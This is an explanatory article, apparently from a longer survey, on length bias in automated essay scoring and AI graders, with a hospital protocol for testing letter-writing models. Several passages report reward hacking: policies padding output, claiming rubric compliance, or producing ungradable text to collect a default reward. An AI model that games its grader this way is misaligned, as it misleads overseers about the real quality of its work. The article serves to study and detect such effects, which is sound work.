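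The best-known classical system is e-rater, which the American testing organization ETS introduced in 1999 to help mark essays in a business-school entrance test. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT and one of e-rater's most persistent critics, worked with a group of students to build the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into paragraphs of grammatical nonsense. E-rater and other scoring programs gave its essays high marks. The essays were long, but they were also full of rare words and elaborate sentences, so the results do not show how much of the mark came from length.

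### Where automated scores count

According to Williamson, automated essay scoring is well established in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use for admissions, and in TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Testing organizations can use an automated score as the only mark, average it with a human examiner's, or use it as a check that sends an essay to a second examiner when the two marks are far apart. A length bias changes the candidate's result directly if the automated mark stands alone, but affects which essays get a second reading if the mark is only a check.

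The Duolingo English Test limits the influence of language models in another way. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) explains that the test divides writing ability into components, and a language model's rating can affect the total only through the component it belongs to. Duolingo argues in its own report that scoring an essay directly with a deep learning model gives up both control over the score and the ability to verify it.

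An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that a rubric alone gives little control over which qualities affect a language model's scores. They took 26 highly rated answers from a Taiwanese English test and had a language model make each one worse on a single criterion, such as grammar, while keeping its length within 10 percent of the original. For each of 25 scoring models, they calculated a "direction" for each criterion from the differences in the model's internal activity between the original and worsened answers. They then shifted the model's activity along these directions while it scored. If the model judged grammar separately, a shift along the grammar direction should have changed the score of an answer with damaged grammar much more than a shift along the vocabulary direction did. The advantage was only about 2 percent of the effect. The models were small and had not been trained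 to follow instructions, so larger commercial scorers may behave differently. But if models separate the criteria named in a rubric this poorly, length may influence scores even when the rubric omits it.

### Length and marks in two studies from 2026

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 publicly downloadable language models mark 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection. American students in grades 6 to 10 wrote the essays after reading source material, and each essay argued a position on one of seven topics, such as driverless cars or the Electoral College. Human raters had given each essay a single score from 1 to 6. Each model received the official rubric and one essay at a time, with instructions to act as an expert rater and use only the rubric. It returned a whole-number score and a one-sentence reason. The models were given no scored example essays.

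The researchers measured agreement by *quadratic weighted kappa*:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays with human score $i$ and model score $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. The best model, GLM-5.2, reached 0.604, and the median was 0.481. Human raters agree with each other at 0.745 on this collection, and a common threshold for using automated scores in real tests is 0.70.

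Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length. The models' correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.51, with a median of 0.42. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth (at least 478 words) 0.78 points lower. Between these two groups, the average human score rose by about 2.2 points, from 1.88 to 4.07, while the median model's rose by only about 0.9.

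The models also scored essays closer to the middle of the scale than people did. They gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for people. Essays that people had scored 6 received an average of 4.00 from the models, and those that people had scored 1 received 2.15. This compression accounts for part of the errors on short and long essays. People mostly gave short essays low scores and long essays high scores, so a scorer that avoids both ends of the scale will overrate short essays and underrate long ones even if length has no effect on its scores.

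An earlier study, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), found a different pattern in two other essay collections. It tested five models and reported length correlations for the one that agreed best with human graders, Llama 3.1-70B. Besides ASAP 2.0, it used DREsS and ELLIPSE. DREsS contains essays by learners of English as a foreign language, with separate scores for content, organization and language. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, with scores for six traits such as grammar and vocabulary.

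| Essays and models | Correlation of human scores with length | Correlation of model scores with length |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, 18 models (median) | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| ASAP 2.0, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The first row compares ranks and the others compare scores, but this barely affects the pattern. The two results on ASAP 2.0 agree closely, but they are not independent because they use essays and human scores from the same collection. On DREsS, the model's scores tracked length about as closely as human scores did, and on ELLIPSE they tracked it somewhat more closely than human scores did. The weak link between model scores and length in the ASAP 2.0 school essays therefore does not describe essay scoring by language models in general.

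The finding may not hold for the strongest models either, because the length correlations cover only the 18 open-weight models. Rangel and Davalos also ran four Claude models, but on only 50 of the essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached an agreement of 0.748, about the level of human raters, with a margin of error from 0.588 to 0.853. A scorer that reproduced human scores more closely on these essays would probably also track length more closely.

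### Why a correlation with length is not a bias

Students who understand the sources, plan quickly and write fluently usually produce more text in a fixed time than those who don't. An argument also needs evidence and a reply to the other side, and a 150-word essay has hardly any room for them. Longer examination essays may therefore be better on average, in which case even a scorer with no length bias would give them higher marks.

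The human scores can't show how much of the correlation is justified, because raters work through large numbers of essays and may unintentionally take length as a sign of effort or development. Rangel and Davalos point out that their measure of agreement rewards a model for reproducing what raters do, including any reliance on length, and that models that give length less weight may follow the rubric more closely. The lower correlation of 0.42 is a defect if the automated score is meant to predict the examiner's mark, but it could be an improvement if the score is meant to measure writing better than examiners do.

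Kucia and colleagues favor the second reading of their ASAP 2.0 result. They suggest that the model keeps more strictly to the rubric's content criteria and avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality. There is a simpler explanation, which is that the models are imprecise. Suppose a model's score $M$ is a noisy copy of the human score $H$, with errors that have nothing to do with the length $L$. Its correlation with length is then

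$$\rho(M,L) = \rho(M,H)\;\rho(H,L)$$

The median correlation between model and human scores in Rangel and Davalos' study was 0.53. If model scores were simply noisy copies of human scores, their correlation with length would fall from the human figure of 0.73 to 0.53 × 0.73, or about 0.39, which is close to the observed median of 0.42. The calculation is rough because it combines medians across models, but it leaves little of the drop to be explained by models giving length less weight than people do. Noise would also explain why models agreed least with people on the topics where the human and model correlations with length were furthest apart, since noisier scores agree less with human scores and also correlate less with length.

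On ELLIPSE, Llama must have responded to length itself, or to something that goes with length, more than the human raters did, because its scores correlated more strongly with length than theirs and noise only weakens a correlation. Either could be reasonable, since a longer essay gives a learner more room to show vocabulary and varied syntax. There may be a similar difference on DREsS, despite the equal correlations. If the model's scores there correlated with the human scores at, say, 0.6, a noisy copy of the human scores would have a length correlation of only 0.22 instead of 0.39. Only a test that varies length while holding quality constant could settle what the models respond to.

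Rangel and Davalos also tested how well word count alone predicts human scores. They used 100 human-scored essays to set the minimum word count for each score level, then used these cutoffs to score the other 900. Agreement with the human scores was 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models achieved. High agreement on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a scorer has evaluated the writing.

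The best results came from combining the models' scores with length, which raised agreement to 0.758, about the same as between two people. In one of the fitted formulas, the combined score is

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,\bar m + 1.39\,\ln(\text{words})$$

where $\bar m$ is the average score from the three best models. Boundaries at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03 convert $s$ into a mark from 1 to 6. A 610-word essay that all three models scored 3 thus received a 4, one point closer to its human score of 5. But doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to $s$, more than the distance between any two neighboring boundaries. If the models' own scores stayed the same, a student with a mark between 2 and 5 could gain at least one mark by writing twice as much.

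For that reason, the researchers advise against using length as a scoring feature when the result has serious consequences. They still suggest that schools combine model scores with length and have teachers review the extreme scores. That may be acceptable for classroom feedback, but students would have a reason to pad their essays if the marks counted toward a qualification. The formula also transfers poorly between some topics. Agreement fell to 0.49 when the researchers fitted the length boundaries on six topics and applied them to the seventh, car-free cities, which had the longest essays.

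### Marking an essay and training a writer

A length bias too small to matter in marking can have a large effect in training. Suppose a scorer has a length bias $b$ of 0.001 points per word. Two equally good essays that differ by 100 words would then score 0.1 points apart, and after rounding to whole marks they would get different marks about one time in ten. If the standard deviation is one point for scores and 150 words for essay lengths, roughly as in ASAP 2.0, this bias alone would produce a correlation of only 0.15 between length and score.

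Now suppose a developer uses the same score as the reward for a policy whose essays vary in length as much as the students' did. With a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, the earlier formula for length drift gives

$$\Delta L = \frac{b\,\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\beta} = \frac{0.001 \times 150^2}{0.1} = 225 \text{ words}$$

An essay of 363 words, the mean length in ASAP 2.0, would grow to 588 words without getting any better. Actual training might lengthen it less, but the effect would still be far larger than one mark in ten.

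The difference arises because a student writes one essay and learns the mark too late to revise it, while a policy writes many essays on each topic, receives a score for every one, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. Training also leads the policy to write texts unlike those used to test the scorer. Few examination candidates state that their essay satisfies the marking criteria, so a validation study might never reveal that a scorer rewards such claims, but the policy that Wang and colleagues trained on rubric scores learned to make them.

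The way a system handles grading errors can affect what a model learns. When Zhao and colleagues trained a writing model with rewards from 0 to 1, an answer received 0.4 whenever the grader failed to return a valid score. For a single examination essay, this default would be only a crude guess, and the examination board could send the essay to a human examiner instead. In training, a policy that earned 0.3 for answers the grader could score would earn more by writing something the grader could not process.

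Students also optimize for scores, though more slowly than language models do. Candidates can practise with scoring software, and teachers can pass on what earned high marks in earlier years. Williamson cites a 2012 framework for evaluating automated scoring, which warns that test-takers who know a program will mark their work are likely to concentrate on what it can measure, and criticizes researchers for largely ignoring this problem. A scorer that agrees well with examiners on essays written for human readers may agree less well when students write for the scorer.

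No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to write using rewards from a scorer designed for examination essays, so it is unknown how much such a scorer would lengthen the writing. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to essay scoring, but it trains the scorer and its written feedback rather than a model that writes essays. The closest substitutes are projects such as Writing-Zero, in which Jia and colleagues trained models using rewards from graders for creative writing. Those graders were trained on preferences between a language model's answers, whereas an examination scorer is designed to match the marks that trained examiners give students' essays, so the effect on length may differ in size.

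### Law and examination rules

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including programs that mark examination essays. Developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and logs, and tell users how accurate the system is and where it fails. They must also design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Organizations that use the system must follow the developer's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

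These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. The new date for high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, includes education among the uses covered by the delay.

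The Act does not mention essay length. Its accuracy requirements are the most relevant, because a scorer that gives padded essays too many marks is inaccurate. The duty to look for biases applies to those that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. It would probably apply most clearly to a length bias that disadvantaged a protected group, such as candidates whose disability slows their writing.

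England, which is outside the EU, has a stricter rule for its regulated qualifications, including GCSEs and A levels, the main school examinations at about ages 16 and 18. In September 2023, Ofqual, the regulator, told all awarding organizations that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work (Ofqual, 2024). Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) repeats this position on the grounds that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions and that AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain. One awarding organization, Gateway Qualifications, points to Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person". Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026, and a notice reproduced by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, confirms that the regulatory approach has not changed.

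Another of Ofqual's rules is that marking must take account of all the admissible evidence in a candidate's response. Williamson notes that without further investigation, nobody could tell whether an opaque AI system had based its mark on only the first half of an answer. A system that did this would tend to underrate long essays whose best points come late. The models in Rangel and Davalos' study did underrate long essays, though imprecision and compressed scores are enough to explain it.

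In Rangel and Davalos' sample, at least two thirds of the models missed the human score by two points or more on the same 36 essays. They scored 24 of these too low, and those 24 had a median length of 674 words, about twice that of the whole sample. Ofqual supports research into using AI to check human marking. If an awarding organization used such models to flag suspicious marks, it would send a disproportionate number of long, highly marked essays for review, and reviewers who trusted the model might then take marks away from essays that deserved them. Williamson recommends monitoring whether such discrepancies affect some groups of candidates more than others, and awarding organizations could use the same records to check whether the discrepancies occur mainly on long essays.

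## How to test for length bias in high-stakes writing

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to draft the letters patients receive after an outpatient appointment. The developer trained the model by reinforcement learning with an AI grader, and the hospital plans to have a second AI grader score each draft before a doctor signs it. Training seems to have made the letters longer. The hospital needs to know whether the extra text helps patients and, if it doesn't, whether the second grader's scores would show that.

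Published practice offers little guidance. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used language models as graders in healthcare. One tested for length bias, 36 did not test for any bias, and 13 involved no human experts. The systematic review *Large language models and artificial intelligence* found four studies in which models wrote new clinic letters. All four used hypothetical cases, and they generally found no improvement. The hospital can still build a test by combining steps that researchers have used separately.

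### Measuring the growth in length

The testers should first check that reinforcement learning really made the letters longer. They generate letters for the same appointments from both the trained policy and the exact checkpoint where reinforcement learning started, using the same sampling settings and length cap. The cap has to be high, because a low one hid part of the growth in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

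Both models must also receive identical input. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe their company's system for answering clinicians' questions. Its benchmark score rose from 0.610 to 0.660, with no change to the system, when the test program passed on whole conversations instead of only the last message. If the two letter-writing models received their input in different ways, the testers could mistake the resulting difference in scores for an effect of training.

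For each appointment $i$, the testers compute the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths:

$$d_i = \log \frac{\text{length of the policy's letter}}{\text{length of the starting checkpoint's letter}}$$

The logarithm of the length ratio gives doubling and halving equal weight, as in Stiennon and colleagues' adjustment for length. An average of 0.095 means that letters typically grew by 10 percent, because $e^{0.095} = 1.10$. Comparing the two models' letters for the same case also removes much of the noise, since a complicated case needs a longer letter from either model.

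The number of appointments needed depends on the smallest growth worth detecting and on how much $d_i$ varies. The standard formula for paired data is

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})\, s}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.5}{0.0953}\right)^2 \approx 216$$

Here $\delta = \log 1.1$ is the growth to detect, and $s$ is the standard deviation of $d_i$. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5 percent, and 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting growth if it is really 10 percent. The testers should check the assumed standard deviation of 0.5 on a small pilot sample. If it were 0.25, they would need only 54 appointments. To detect growth of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would need about 824.

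*The Judge Is Not Impartial* includes a similar calculation, with 90 percent power, for its comparison of medical graders. Using 90 percent power would raise the hospital's required sample size from 216 to about 289.

Testers should fix the sample size before they see any results. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tried a new rule for handling short questions, and it seemed to raise the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases. On all 525 cases, it lowered the score by 2.5 points. A team that stopped testing as soon as the result looked good would have kept a rule that lowered the score.

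Adding appointments to the test does not show how much the length would vary if the developer repeated the training. This variation matters to a researcher who wants to know what a training method does in general, but less to the hospital, which will use this one checkpoint.

### Comparing the grader's scores with experts' scores

The growth in length reveals nothing about the second grader. To test it, the hospital needs experts to score a sample of letters without seeing the AI scores. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on the reliability of language-model ratings, recommends regressing the difference between the two scores on length:

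$$M_i - H_i = a + b\,z_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the AI score for letter $i$ and $H_i$ is the experts' average score. The variable $z_i$ is the letter's length, measured in standard deviations from the average, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The slope $b$ estimates how many more points the grader gives than the experts do for each additional standard deviation of length.

Kishore illustrates the method with 120 short requests by learners of English, scored from 0 to 5 by three people and three language models. The slope was 0.23 points per standard deviation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.32. Kishore simulated the data and built in the length bias, so the figure is not evidence about real graders. But the example shows that a scorer can pass the usual checks and still favor length. The AI scores correlated at 0.88 with the human scores and had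 almost the same average, and they agreed with individual raters better than the raters agreed with one another.

Researchers often check an AI grader by comparing its scores with those of human experts. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal-court judgments, had four legal experts review 50 cases because its AI grader might favor verbosity. The grader's scores on four aspects of quality correlated with the experts' at 0.45 to 0.77. A grader with a length bias could still produce correlations of that size, so using the experts' scores in a regression on length would be more informative than checking agreement alone.

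The regression assumes that the grader and the experts use the scale the same way. A grader that compresses the scale, as the models in Rangel and Davalos' study did, can appear to penalize length even if it has no length bias. Suppose it spreads its scores half as widely as the experts do, so that $M = \text{constant} + 0.5H$. The difference $M - H$ falls by half a point for every extra point the experts award. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.73 with length, the slope is −0.5 × 0.73, or about −0.37.

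Kishore suggests adding the experts' average $H_i$ to the regression as a second predictor, but this can cause the opposite error. Expert scores are noisy, so they capture only part of a letter's quality. If longer letters tend to be better, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of quality that the experts' scores missed. With the variances of Kishore's simulated human ratings, an unbiased grader would appear to favor length by about 0.06 points per standard deviation when three experts score each letter, and by about 0.13 when one does. The hospital should therefore use at least three experts per letter and report both regressions. Kishore also suggests a latent-variable model, which estimates the experts' errors explicitly.

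A regression against expert scores can't detect a bias that the experts share. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers from four AI systems to questions that doctors had asked in practice. For all four systems, the physicians preferred the system's answer more often than not, on both accuracy and completeness, when it was the longer of the two. The longer answers may have been better, or the physicians may have taken length as a sign of quality. To separate these explanations, the testers can add padded and truncated letters like those in Soumik's test, after doctors have confirmed that the padding adds nothing useful.

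### Why a length-adjusted win rate measures less

Once the testers know that training made the letters longer, they may want to adjust the comparison between the two models for length. The adjusted result is easy to misread because length is partly a *mediator*, a step through which training produces its effect. For example, the added text may include an instruction that the patient needs. The raw win rate reflects the whole effect of training on the reader's choice, while the length-adjusted win rate estimates only the part that would remain if the letters were equally long.

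Suppose training raises a letter's score by 0.2 points through clearer wording, 0.3 through added instructions about medication, and 0.1 because some readers simply like longer letters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the total of 0.6 points gives a raw win rate of 65 percent. If adjusting for length removes everything that came with the extra length, 0.2 points remain, which gives a win rate of 55 percent. The real benefit is 0.5 points, or 62 percent, which is much closer to the raw figure. With more padding and fewer instructions, the adjusted figure would be closer.

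Patients sometimes want more text. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery on a scale from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. Physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the language model's 3.4. In another survey, *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, people preferred an AI answer to a human one, and their ratings of the two differed most on length. The AI answer was much longer and more structured, and the researchers conclude that they can't separate better communication from these differences.

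Adjustment has a further problem when something else affects both length and preference. In complicated cases, for example, the policy might write much longer letters and make more mistakes. Readers would reject those letters for the mistakes, and the regression would underestimate how much they like length itself.

Raw and adjusted results can even favor different systems. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, compares the two ways of turning a rubric into a reward, separate verdicts on each criterion and a single overall score. The developers evaluated the trained models on two sets of health questions, using this adjustment:

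$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the raw score from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, and $c$ sets the penalty. On a 100-point scale, every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 2.94 points on HealthBench Professional and 7.84 on HealthBench Hard.

| Training reward | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
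| Criteria judged separately | 68.3 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 3.8 |
| Single score for the whole rubric | 64.1 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 31.9 |

The model trained with each criterion judged separately has higher raw scores than the other model on both measures, but lower length-adjusted scores. On HealthBench Professional, the gaps between raw and adjusted scores imply that its responses average about 10,100 characters and the other model's about 5,600. Any penalty above roughly one point per 1,000 characters, about a third of the official rate, would put the other model ahead on that benchmark.

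The penalty deducts as much per character for a dosage instruction as for a platitude, so it does not estimate bias. A hospital could reasonably set such a penalty, because longer letters take time to read. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Physicians with access to AI drafts sent longer replies and spent more time reading, with no change in the time they spent replying.

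The report on KMed-31B also compares the finished model with its starting model, as the hospital would. On HealthBench Hard, the gain was 18.9 points before adjustment for length and 6.8 after. On HealthBench Professional, it was 12.3 points before and 8.9 after. Some improvement therefore remained after the adjustment, although a language model did all the grading.

### Three ways to hold length equal

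| Method | What the testers do | What the result describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical adjustment | Fit preferences against length and predict the result at equal length | An estimated comparison at equal length | Depends on the fitted curve and can remove useful content |
| Length-matched pairs | Keep only pairs of similar length | Appointments where the lengths happened to agree | Discards most pairs and may leave the simple cases |
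| Fixed word budget | Give both models the same target and have them revise letters that miss it | Performance under a limit | Neither model writes as it would without the limit |

Adjustment uses every pair, whether the testers use Google's length ratio or AlpacaEval's more elaborate regression. Matching doesn't require fitting a curve, but it discards most pairs. If letters grew by 10 percent and the logarithms of the length ratios follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 0.5 assumed earlier, only about 15 percent of pairs, or 32 of the 216, would have lengths within 10 percent of each other. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, distinguishing a 65 percent win rate from an even match with 90 percent power takes about 114 comparisons, so the hospital would need roughly 770 appointments to get enough matched pairs.

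A word budget suits patient letters best, because the hospital could impose the same limit in real use, with a word-counting loop like the one Zarei and colleagues used. The testers should still compare the letters at their natural lengths. If the policy wins at natural length but not under the budget, its advantage depended on writing more, and the testers can judge whether the extra words were useful only by examining the content.

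### Expert review and a second grader

Feng and colleagues' study is a good model for the expert review. Physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty, shown in random order, without knowing which system had written each answer. The researchers chose the main outcome in advance and excluded ratings submitted in under 10 seconds. Even so, two physicians who judged the same pair agreed only about three quarters of the time, which is another reason to use several experts. The physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison. At that rate, having three experts judge each of 216 pairs would take about 23 hours in total, and longer if they also record errors.

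Recording errors is worth the time because preference is an unreliable guide to safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons by clinicians, who also rated the answers from −2 to +2. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, received a negative rating for harmlessness 18 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for DeepSeek-Chat, which came third. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures don't rank their safety. But length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than accuracy and harmlessness did.

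The experts should also say whether they would trust the letter. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, reviewers rated the AI letters equal to the physicians' in completeness, correctness and conciseness at least 88 percent of the time for each quality. But both reviewers trusted 85.3 percent of the AI letters, compared with 95.5 percent of the physicians'.

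For omissions and false claims, the testers can borrow from Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o split each conversation and each note into single claims, from which the researchers calculated

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims in the conversation that the note includes}}{\text{all claims in the conversation}}$$

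$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the note that the conversation supports}}{\text{all claims in the note}}$$

The reward combined recall and precision. On conversations from a dataset not used in training, recall rose from 0.65 to 0.70 and precision from 0.89 to 0.91. The notes therefore omitted less without becoming less accurate, at least as measured by the kind of grader that had supplied the reward.

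Testers need to change both measures to detect padding. Recall gives every claim equal weight, so a letter can score higher by including details that no patient needs. Doctors should list the essential facts of each appointment before anyone sees the letters, and testers should count how many each letter omits.

The testers should count false statements per letter as well as measure precision, because precision can rise when a letter gets worse. If 18 of a letter's 20 claims are correct, its precision is 0.90. Adding ten true but trivial claims raises it to 0.93, but the patient still receives two false statements. If a letter contains more claims at the same error rate, as Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical answers, it has more false statements but the same precision.

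A second AI grader can extend these checks to more letters than the experts have time to read. It should come from a different model family than both the policy and the grader used in training, because the policy has learned what the training grader rewards. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, all eight medical graders ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. Li and colleagues add that related models share gaps in their knowledge, so a related grader may miss the errors that the policy makes.

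Different graders also use different standards. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as grader and 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so testers should compare the policy with its starting checkpoint separately under each grader. If the policy has a large advantage under the training grader but none under the other, it has probably learned the training grader's particular standards.

Experts are still needed when several models do the grading. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but the three models' combined rankings had an average correlation of −0.07 with the physicians' rankings. That figure is imprecise because there were only four systems to rank, but it does not support replacing physicians with a panel of models.

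### Decision rules

The hospital should write down its decision rules before the test begins. With the KMed-31B results, a team that chose between raw and adjusted scores after the test could have justified either reward. The rules in the table are examples, and clinicians would have to set the actual limits.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval for growth is below 10 percent | Treat length as stable, but complete the checks for errors |
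| Letters grew, essential omissions fell, false statements per letter did not rise, and experts preferred the new letters | Accept the longer letters |
| Letters grew and AI scores rose, but omissions did not fall and experts saw no improvement | Reject the policy and correct the training grader |
| False statements per letter rose by more than the agreed margin | Reject the policy, whatever the other results |
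| The confidence interval for the second grader's length slope includes 0.1 points or more | Do not let its score decide which letters a doctor reads closely |

Length counts as stable only if the whole confidence interval for growth lies below 10 percent. This rule is stricter than a finding of "no significant growth", which a small test can produce even when letters have grown a good deal. With 216 appointments and a standard deviation of 0.5, measured growth must be under about 3 percent to meet it.

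Measuring rare errors requires a larger sample. If experts find no dangerous statement in 216 letters, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4 percent. This uses the standard approximation that, when no errors are found, the upper 95 percent limit is 3 divided by the number of letters. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 letters with no dangerous statements. The hospital could require a doctor to check every letter for dangerous statements until that many have been checked.

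If the developer responds to a failed test by penalizing length, the hospital should repeat all the checks on letters from the retrained policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment in which a length penalty shortened a model's answers as intended but also made them overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The paper recommends tracking several traits at once, including expressed confidence, on the trained policy's own outputs. For example, a shortened patient letter might say "the scan shows" instead of "the scan suggests", and measuring only word count would miss that change.
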